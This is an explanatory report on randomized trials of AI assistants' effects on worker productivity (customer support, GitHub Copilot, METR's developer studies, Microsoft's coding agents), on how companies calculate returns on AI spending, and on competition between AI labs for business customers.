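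In many small firms the line between official and unofficial use is unclear. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. An employee at one of these firms who pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot isn't breaking a formal AI policy, but the owner may not know where the customer's details have gone.

Unofficial use at work is a source of future business customers for the labs. An employee who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and uses it at work counts as a consumer in OpenAI's accounts, and the employer may not appear in Ramp's index. If the employer later buys seats for everyone, OpenAI's business revenue rises and some of its consumer revenue disappears, even though the same people may be doing the same work with the same model.

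## Experiments on whether AI assistants make workers more productive

Comparing workers who use an AI tool with workers who don't usually gives a wrong estimate of the tool's effect, because the two groups already differed before the tool arrived. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer support agents at a large American software company, which gave some of them an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the first group had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without the assistant, and agents get faster with experience. After accounting for both, the paper estimates that the assistant increased output by 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%.

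Workers can misjudge how much time an AI assistant saves them, and even whether it speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomized trial, researchers measure the results themselves. They also assign the tool at random, so in a large enough trial the two groups differ only in whether they have it.

Most of the trials below tested models from 2022 to 2025, which are far less capable than today's agents. The trials are therefore better evidence of how an assistant changes people's work than of how good current assistants are.

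### Customer support

The software company had 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Starting in autumn 2020, it gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The assistant's maker had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to send them. The average chat, previously 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

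The weakest fifth of agents gained most, resolving 36% more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The strongest fifth resolved no more problems than before, and a slightly smaller share of their chats ended in a solution. (People still quote figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices, which come from the first draft by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023).)

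The main objection to the 15% estimate is that managers chose who got the assistant and when. The company had run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no data on its control group. To check for favouritism, they repeated the analysis using the date the assistant first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it. Chat times fell by about the same amount, and the gain in problems resolved was larger. Managers picking the best people within a team therefore can't explain the result, though they could still have started with the best teams.

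The Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a four-week randomized trial with 5,940 support agents in early 2024. About half were given an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents with the assistant identified the problem 8.2% faster but finished the whole chat only 1.1% faster, a saving of about six seconds (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026).

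The gain may be so much smaller because Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes and the assistant helped only at the start. Agents often had to wait for a seller or an internal system to approve a solution, which a drafting tool doesn't speed up. Agents also used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of those with access never used them.

Among Alibaba customers who rated their chats, the share giving one or two stars out of five fell by 1.2 percentage points with the assistant, from about 35%. But the assistant made no measurable difference to the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which was 38%.

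As in the American company, the best agents did worse with the assistant. The top fifth by earlier ratings received lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted support again. They used the suggestions less than their colleagues did, so they probably weren't relying on them too much. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant interrupted them. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer in their other chats before returning to the customer. All the agents in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, so it didn't test how veterans would respond.

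### Do novices learn, or only borrow?

An assistant could help novices by teaching them the job or by doing the parts they can't do yet. The employer gets the same extra output either way, except when the tool is unavailable or the novice has to judge whether its answer is right.

The software company's assistant occasionally broke down, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether agents had learned from it. During breakdowns, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month had barely improved. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely improved, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. This looks like learning, but breakdowns were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and customers' questions during a breakdown may have been unusual.

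A shorter experiment suggests the opposite. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) had 1,174 adults solve a workplace-style business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then do a follow-up exercise without AI. The assistant improved everyone's work on the first task, and people with less education gained much more. In the follow-up, education still made a difference. The two results are compatible because one online session gives people far less chance to learn than months of chats with real customers.

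Job experience may also be a poor guide to who benefits from AI assistants. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) had participants study a technical subject by themselves, with either a language model or ordinary materials. The model raised average performance, but neither grades nor previous knowledge predicted who would benefit. The people who gained were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them. A new employee may be better at this than an experienced colleague.

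AI doesn't always bring beginners up to the level of experts. Researchers at Harvard Business School gave AI to 78 workers for tasks outside their own field, according to *Coding was never a bottleneck*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. Everyone came up with ideas equally well, but the workers whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse than the experts at carrying them out.

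### Email, meetings and documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts an assistant inside Outlook, Word and the video-meeting program Teams. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft tested it on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, giving it to a random half for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups using activity records from the software.

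Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and those with access to Copilot spent 1.3 hours less than those without it. For people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. This estimate attributes the entire difference between the groups to the extra regular users that access created. If access turns about 36 workers in every 100 into regular users, and the 100 save 130 hours a week between them, each regular user saves 3.6 hours.

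An employer that buys everyone a seat gets the 1.3 hours on average. It can get closer to 3.6 only by persuading more people to use the tool or by cancelling idle seats. Use also varied between firms. The average worker opened Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm that used it least and 75% at the firm that used it most. A worker's firm predicted their use much better than their industry or previous work habits did.

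Workers used Copilot most in Teams, but their time in meetings didn't change. They also didn't produce significantly more documents. Regular users completed co-written documents in about 25% less time, while documents with a single author took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues think workers changed what they could change alone. A worker can clear an inbox faster without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting takes everyone's agreement. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, and the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot.

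The trial didn't measure productivity. Microsoft recorded how long people spent in its programs, but not what they wrote or what they did with the hours they saved. Regular users gained four hours a week of "concentration time", but this meant blocks of at least half an hour without email, so it rises almost automatically when email time falls. Nobody checked whether replies written faster were as good as the slower ones, or whether colleagues had to write back for clarification. People did send just as many replies, and just as promptly.

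### Code completion at three companies

Programmers' productivity looks easier to measure because companies keep records of every change to their code. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which is merged into the product if a colleague reviews and approves it. For *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests in trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Copilot was then mainly an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed.

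The table compares two estimates from the same data. The first uses the random draw. The second doesn't, and instead compares programmers before and after they started using Copilot with others who hadn't started yet, which is the only comparison most companies can make.

| Company | Developers | Change in pull requests, using the random draw | Standard error | Change, ignoring the random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
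| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 points | +8% |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 points | +53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 points | +2% |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | 10 points | +6% |

The combined gain of 26% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The estimates for Accenture and the manufacturer are too imprecise to show a gain on their own. Estimates that ignore the random assignment were much lower than the experimental ones at two companies and much higher at the third, so a company without a control group can't tell whether its own estimate is too high or too low.

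Several things went wrong in these trials. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the company had to send reminders. It then ended the trial early because developers in the control group had heard about the tool and wanted it too. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. That trial's rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

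Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, as less experienced customer support workers did from an AI assistant. None of the three trials tested how well the developers could work without Copilot afterwards.

The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of code that reviewers approved rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of attempts in which the code compiled fell by 17%, which suggests that some developers accepted suggestions and relied on the compiler to find mistakes.

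Counting pull requests also misses the effect on reviewers. If a developer with Copilot sends more code for review to a colleague in the control group, the colleague has less time to write code, which inflates Copilot's measured benefit. Microsoft reduced this problem by assigning about two thirds of its developers to the trial groups by team, but developers also review code from other teams.

Two trials that timed the work, one at Google and one at the research organisation METR, had opposite results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error. The task was closer to everyday work than those in some earlier experiments, one of which found a 56% speed-up on writing a very basic web server, something that probably appears many times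 in the text models learn from.

### Slower with AI, and sure of being faster

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the developer could use AI. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flips, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller ones.

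Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reading the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. That may be why they felt faster, if people judge how long a job took partly by how tiring it was.

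The trial had only sixteen developers, and the plausible range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The conditions also favoured working without AI, since the developers knew the projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on new projects and unfamiliar code, and said that more reliable models might speed up even these developers. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, but those with experience of it slowed down by a similar amount, so lack of practice probably wasn't the main cause.

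The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and is not a finding about today's agents. The gap between people's perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss, and it is a concern for companies that measure AI's benefits by surveying their staff.

### Why METR had to change its design

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers' time by 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

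METR thinks both figures are probably too low because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

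Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial would show no saving.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another until it finishes. If three agents each take an hour and the developer writes down an hour for each, the trial records three hours for what may have been one hour of work. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, though it believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

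It is considering several replacements, each with a weakness. Paying more for shorter, more intensive trials might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them choosing what to submit, but would lose the realism that made the first trial useful. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them holding back tasks, but might drive away even more of the enthusiasts.

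METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they produced with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard wasn't worth building by hand.

The workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly. The developers in METR's first trial overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 minutes of work against an estimated 80). If the survey respondents overrated it by as much, the true effect would be between a small loss and a gain of a third. The respondents may judge better now that they have more practice and stronger tools, but the survey didn't measure their output.

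### Agents at Microsoft in 2026

The largest study of the newer agents comes from Microsoft and was not a randomized trial. In early 2026 the company gave its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) looked at engineers who were using either one in the second week of January. They estimated how many pull requests these early users would have merged without the agents, based on the records of engineers who never used them. Over the next four months, the early users merged 24% more than that estimate, with a range of 15% to 34%.

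The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain came on top of whatever those tools contributed. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but that difference could easily be chance, so it did not clearly fade.

The people who picked up a new tool in its first week were presumably keen on it, and some may have been heading into a busy spring anyway. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found no gain, so the early users weren't already pulling ahead. The check can't detect something that changed for them in January, such as a big product release. It also doesn't show that a reluctant engineer whose manager insists on the agent would gain as much.

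Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. The researchers don't treat this as proof that using agents caused the increase, because having many small, easy fixes in a week can lead to both more agent use and more merged pull requests.

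The gain was about twice as large for Copilot CLI users as for Claude Code users. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, as they point out. The two tools also went to different engineers, because Microsoft gave Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which tool to buy.

Junior engineers gained more than mid-level engineers, although some colleagues worried about them. One engineer doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use the agents as effectively as senior staff. This concern can be valid despite the gains, because a count of merged pull requests doesn't show whether the junior understood the code.

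### More code for colleagues to check

The extra code also has to be reviewed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 the individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains.

Faros is a vendor and had no control group, so these figures need some care. The percentages can also mislead. A developer who went from ten changes and one bug a month to twelve changes and 1.6 bugs would match them and might still be better off, depending on how serious the bugs are and who has to fix them.

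O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code, found a similar bottleneck in 28 million test runs. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the typical team's activity on the main version of its product fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Producing more drafts raises a developer's productivity less if the drafts wait in a queue.

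Some employers have made pull request counts a worse measure of how much AI helps by turning them into targets, which gives engineers a reason to split one change into two. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026.

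## Whether companies earn back what they spend on AI

An employer profits from faster work only if it does something with the time saved. What a company gains in a year from an AI tool for its staff is roughly:

Gain = (labour cost × share of time saved × share of that time turned into money) − licences − tokens − set-up − checking

A company gains money from saved time when it pays for fewer hours or sells more in the same hours. Set-up covers connecting the tool to the company's systems and training people to use it. Checking is the extra time staff spend finding and correcting the model's mistakes. The return on investment (ROI) is the gain divided by the total of the four costs.

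### A support desk with 200 agents

Suppose a support desk employs 200 agents at $50,000 each, so its labour costs $10 million a year. An assistant lets them resolve 15% more cases an hour, the average gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found at the American software company. The same cases then take 87% of the time they took before (1 ÷ 1.15), so the desk can save at most 13% of its labour costs, which is $1.3 million a year, or the pay of 26 agents.

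The company won't turn all the saved time into money in the first year, because the savings are spread across 200 people, a few minutes at a time. Suppose it turns 40% of that time into money by leaving about ten jobs unfilled when people quit, which saves $522,000. Licences at $60 per agent per month cost $144,000, and set-up costs $300,000. The company is left with $78,000, a return of about 18% on its spending. The licences include the tokens, and the 15% time saving already allows for the time agents spend reading and correcting suggestions.

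The table shows how the $78,000 changes when one input is half or twice as large.

| Input | Starting value | First-year result if halved | First-year result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saved time turned into money | 40% | loss of $183,000 | gain of $599,000 |
| Extra cases per hour | 15% | loss of $165,000 | gain of $479,000 |
| Set-up | $300,000 | gain of $228,000 | loss of $222,000 |
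| Licences | $144,000 | gain of $150,000 | loss of $66,000 |

The share turned into money matters most, and it depends more on the employer than on the model. The desk breaks even in its first year if that share is 34%. From the second year, when there is no set-up to pay for, 11% is enough.

Trials suggest the gain in speed can also be much smaller than 15%. Alibaba's support agents finished chats only 1.1% faster with an assistant. The same gain on this desk would free staff time worth about $110,000, which is less than the licences cost.

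### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. After a month, Klarna said the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit, or about $57,000 per agent replaced. Klarna bought much of its support from outside contractors, so it could cut its spending quickly by ordering fewer hours.

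In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, and that November credited it with the work of 853 agents and savings of $60 million. All of these figures are Klarna's own, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of the period.

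In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was taking 2,000 calls a week off its staff. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal and said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the workers stay.

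Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak grounds for the cuts. Spread over 45 people, that is about nine calls a day each, which seems light for a call centre. The bank had counted the calls the bot took, but it needed to know how much work was left for people.

### Bills that grow with use

Many companies now pay for AI by the token, which makes the cost in the formula hard to predict. If each agent on the example desk resolves two cases an hour for 1,800 hours a year, the desk handles 720,000 cases. The earlier estimate for a support conversation on GPT-6.2 Astra with some reasoning was 20 cents, so the tokens would cost $144,000, the same as the licences.

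If the company replaced the assistant with an agent that looks up orders and checks policies, calling the model ten times per case, the bill would rise to $1.44 million, more than the value of all the time the assistant freed. Cached input would cut the bill considerably, but it would still exceed the $144,000 budgeted. An agent that closes cases by itself would also save more labour.

Alicia Mullery, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes AI costs as "probabilistic and determined at runtime", according to NDTV (2026). This means the buyer learns the price of a task only after the model has finished it. More than a third of AI projects have run over budget, according to ITPro's *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'*. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, a fifth of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use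 of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

The consulting firm Deloitte found that 71% of businesses track their total spending on tokens, but many can't tell which activities cause it, according to TechRadar's *'The progress is real'* (2026). Such a company can't work out the return on any single use of AI. Some businesses have responded by running open-weight models themselves. TechRadar names Revolut, the British financial company, as one of them. These businesses pay for the infrastructure and usually get a weaker model, but their costs are predictable.

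The heaviest users have an even harder time earning back what they spend on AI. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend a median of about $122,000 a year per employee. If a programmer who costs $200,000 a year merges 24% more code changes with an agent, as Microsoft's early users did, the time saved is worth about $39,000, assuming that merged changes measure output. Spending three times that much pays off only if the agents do work that staff would not otherwise have done, or if the company sells the output. Many of the top 1% are technology companies that probably build the tokens into their own products.

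### What managers report

Surveys of managers give different results on whether AI pays, largely because their questions differ. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) covers 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies. Gartner surveyed 2,002 technology chiefs between May and July. TechRadar reports Deloitte's results, and ITPro reports the results of another Gartner survey and of a survey of chief executives by the consulting firm PwC. In the table, a smaller share of respondents agrees with more demanding claims.

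| What respondents said | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return on AI is positive | 80% | managers and executives at large US companies | Wharton and GBK Collective |
| AI has added something to operating profit | 37% | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| The return on AI is strongly positive | 28% | managers and executives at large US companies | Wharton and GBK Collective |
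| AI is increasing revenue now | 28% | businesses surveyed by Deloitte | TechRadar |
| AI has added significant value | 13% | 2,002 technology chiefs | NDTV |
| AI has both cut costs and raised revenue | about 12% | chief executives surveyed by PwC | ITPro |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has had a significant impact | 6% | McKinsey's respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Productivity gains have brought the desired cost savings | 3% | organisations surveyed by Gartner | ITPro |

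Most managers think AI does some good, but few see much financial benefit in their company's accounts. McKinsey's respondents also reported modest gains within single departments. In supply chains, customer operations and manufacturing, roughly four in ten said AI had lowered costs, and about two thirds or more of those put the saving at 10% or less.

McKinsey, Deloitte and PwC sell advice on using AI, and Gartner sells research to people who buy AI. All four say roughly that AI can be profitable but that most companies haven't yet worked out how, and they benefit from that message. This is a reason to be wary of their recommendations, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

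Managers can overrate AI because they often chose it. Wharton and GBK Collective found that 73% of leaders thought AI had significantly changed how work gets done, against 58% of junior and mid-level employees. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. Programmers in the METR trial made a more extreme version of the same error, feeling faster while working more slowly.

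Self-reported returns can also be too low. A technology chief sees the cost of AI in their own department's budget, but the benefit may appear in sales or support. Small savings spread over thousands of people don't appear on any line of the accounts. More than a quarter of the McKinsey respondents who use AI at work were mid-level managers or individual contributors, many of whom would have to guess how AI affected operating profit.

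Executives at over 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These forecasts may be unreliable. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

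### The claim that 95% of projects return nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT NANDA, a project at MIT that develops technology for AI agents, reported in August 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30 billion to $40 billion of investment in generative AI. Technology shares fell that week, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, attributed the fall to the report.

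The 95% comes from figures on custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for one particular task. NANDA found that 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. Wiblin, a podcaster at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. NANDA's text gives 95% as the failure rate, which counts the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

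The figures also leave out ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed. NANDA's reason was that these tools mainly help individuals and don't show up in company profits, which may be true, but NANDA didn't measure it.

NANDA counted a project as a success if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. It collected these judgments in interviews and did not check them against company accounts. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) quotes the report's warning that six months of observation may be too short to judge complex systems. By NANDA's count, big companies took nine months or more to get from pilot to full use, so many of their projects could not have succeeded in that time.

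According to Wiblin, the 5% figure seems to come from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%, even if the 52 were a random sample. NANDA hasn't published the underlying data. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach called on it to release the data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

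NANDA also had something to gain from its conclusion that business tools fail because they don't learn or remember. It recommended AI agents that do, which is the kind of technology the group was working on. Wiblin goes too far the other way in saying that a quarter of pilots easily turned a profit, since NANDA also counted productivity gains as successes. The report is weak evidence for either view. A review from Harvard's Belfer Center cites it alongside McKinsey's survey from later that year, in which 39% of respondents reported some effect on operating profit.

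### What payroll records and company accounts show

Economists have started to check the surveys against records kept for other purposes. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to payroll records. The workers were in eleven occupations where chatbots should help most, including accounting, programming and customer support. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbot users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. The same was true of daily users and people who reported large time savings.

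Pay shows only the worker's share of any gain, and the employer could be keeping the rest. But employment and wage bills didn't change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so those workplaces weren't saving on labour. Any profit must have come from selling more or better work. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test that because their data on company accounts end in 2022. Their payroll data end in December 2024, before most companies used agents.

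Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI. Content drafting and ideas made up 42% of the new AI-related work, but 35% was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers often mentioned detecting homework written by AI, and a tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots. This is the checking cost in the formula, and some of it falls on people who don't benefit from chatbots.

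Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study for the Bank of Korea, found that AI cut Korean workers' working time by 3.8%, but that those who saved more time hardly produced more. They seem to have taken the gain mainly as leisure on the job. In the Danish survey, fewer than 10% of users reported taking extra breaks. The two countries may differ, or people may be reluctant to tell a government statistics agency that they take extra breaks. Whether workers spent the saved time on leisure or on more emails, their employers earned little from it.

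The closest evidence on whether companies earn back what they spend on AI comes from company accounts. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search the transcripts of 340,361 calls between listed companies and their investors for signs that a company was really using AI. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that hadn't adopted it. Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their matches. Since then it has grown 1.6 points faster, while their employment has grown 0.7 points more slowly.

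That looks like the beginning of a return, but the 1.6-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from about zero to 3.3. Adopters' profit margins also rose by about 2 points, but their margins already differed from those of the matched companies before they adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that companies that talk about AI to investors may be restructuring at the same time. Many of these companies also sell AI products, so part of the gain may come from those sales rather than from staff working faster.

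In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used Ramp's payment records to follow 21,559 American firms. The third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after adopting it than similar firms that adopted later. The other two thirds saw no clear change. Heavy spenders evidently don't earn their money back by cutting jobs overall, but expected growth may explain both their AI spending and their hiring. The employment gains were concentrated in the information sector.

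Other studies attribute returns to skilled staff. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures AI investment by how many employees have AI skills. Companies that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the decade before. The think tank ITIF estimates that sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years to 2024 at a company whose AI investment was one standard deviation above average. Babina and colleagues attribute the gain to company-specific knowledge, such as how to fit a model to the company's own data and routines. A company that only buys user licences for AI tools acquires little of this knowledge.

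*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) shows that large American companies with deeper AI use did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may be more eager to try AI, which would hide any gain from it.

### Why returns are slow, and how to find out

Many companies have added AI without changing how they work. An assistant that drafts a refund decision in ten seconds doesn't help the customer if a supervisor approves refunds only twice a day. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the companies that credited AI with large profits had redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. But only 92 respondents were in the successful group, and success may have led to the redesign, since a company that is doing well with AI has more money and more reason to change. A better test would be to give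 the same tool to many similar teams and redesign the work of a random half. If old routines are the obstacle, both halves should save time on individual tasks, but only the redesigned teams should finish more work.

Another possibility is that companies save time but don't benefit from it. Gartner found that organisations redirected only 21% of freed time into more innovative work, according to ITPro. An employer could check this by tracking whether overtime, vacancies or the backlog shrink after the tool is introduced. If lost time is the main problem, returns should be highest where a company can easily buy fewer hours, as Klarna could from its contractors, and low in salaried offices no matter how long they have had the tool.

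Returns may also take time. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects the same pattern with AI. In what economists call a productivity J-curve, a company first pays for data, training and reorganisation, which lowers its productivity, and gains later. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found this pattern at American factories that adopted older kinds of AI. Their productivity fell at first, and the early adopters that got through the losses later grew faster on average.

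PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) covers 60 executives at big companies. Nearly all reported some return from AI, but only 5% to 10% said it had fully paid for itself, and at least half expected that to take five or six years. The desk in the example would pay for itself in one year, but it needed little reorganisation. Wharton and GBK Collective found strong returns at half of the companies with one approved AI platform and at 9% of those still experimenting, though the experimenters may just have started later.

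The upturn that Rice and Guerrini found after ChatGPT fits the J-curve, but it could also come from better models, which arrived as the projects got older. Comparing companies that adopted AI in different years would help separate the two explanations. If returns lag adoption, companies that began in 2023 should now be ahead of otherwise similar companies that began in 2025. If better models explain the upturn, both groups should improve together.

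McKinsey's survey is slight evidence against the idea that AI projects take time to pay off. The share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed about the same. If projects were paying off as they aged, the second share should have risen, unless enough newcomers were still in the costly early phase to cancel out the increase. Rising token bills could also have offset the gains, in which case departments would report savings, but these would disappear once the company deducted what it pays for AI.

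## Competition and the timing of model releases

Companies that aren't sure AI pays for itself have good reason to keep looking for a better or cheaper model. A lab with a strong new release can therefore win customers within weeks, then lose them when a rival responds with its own. Each week a lab spends testing a finished model costs it potential revenue.

### How fast customers move

Market share has swung most sharply on the model marketplace OpenRouter. OpenAI's share of business spending there on OpenAI and Anthropic combined rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 launched in September, but has since fallen back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which describes a Wall Street Journal chart. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reported that Anthropic had begun releasing its cheaper Claude 5.5 models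 in late September. Google then gained on Anthropic even faster, rising from a quarter to more than half of the two companies' combined sales on OpenRouter in about a month, helped by its Neon model, which was released on November 18 at prices 25% below those of Claude Opus 5.5 (Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA*, 2026).

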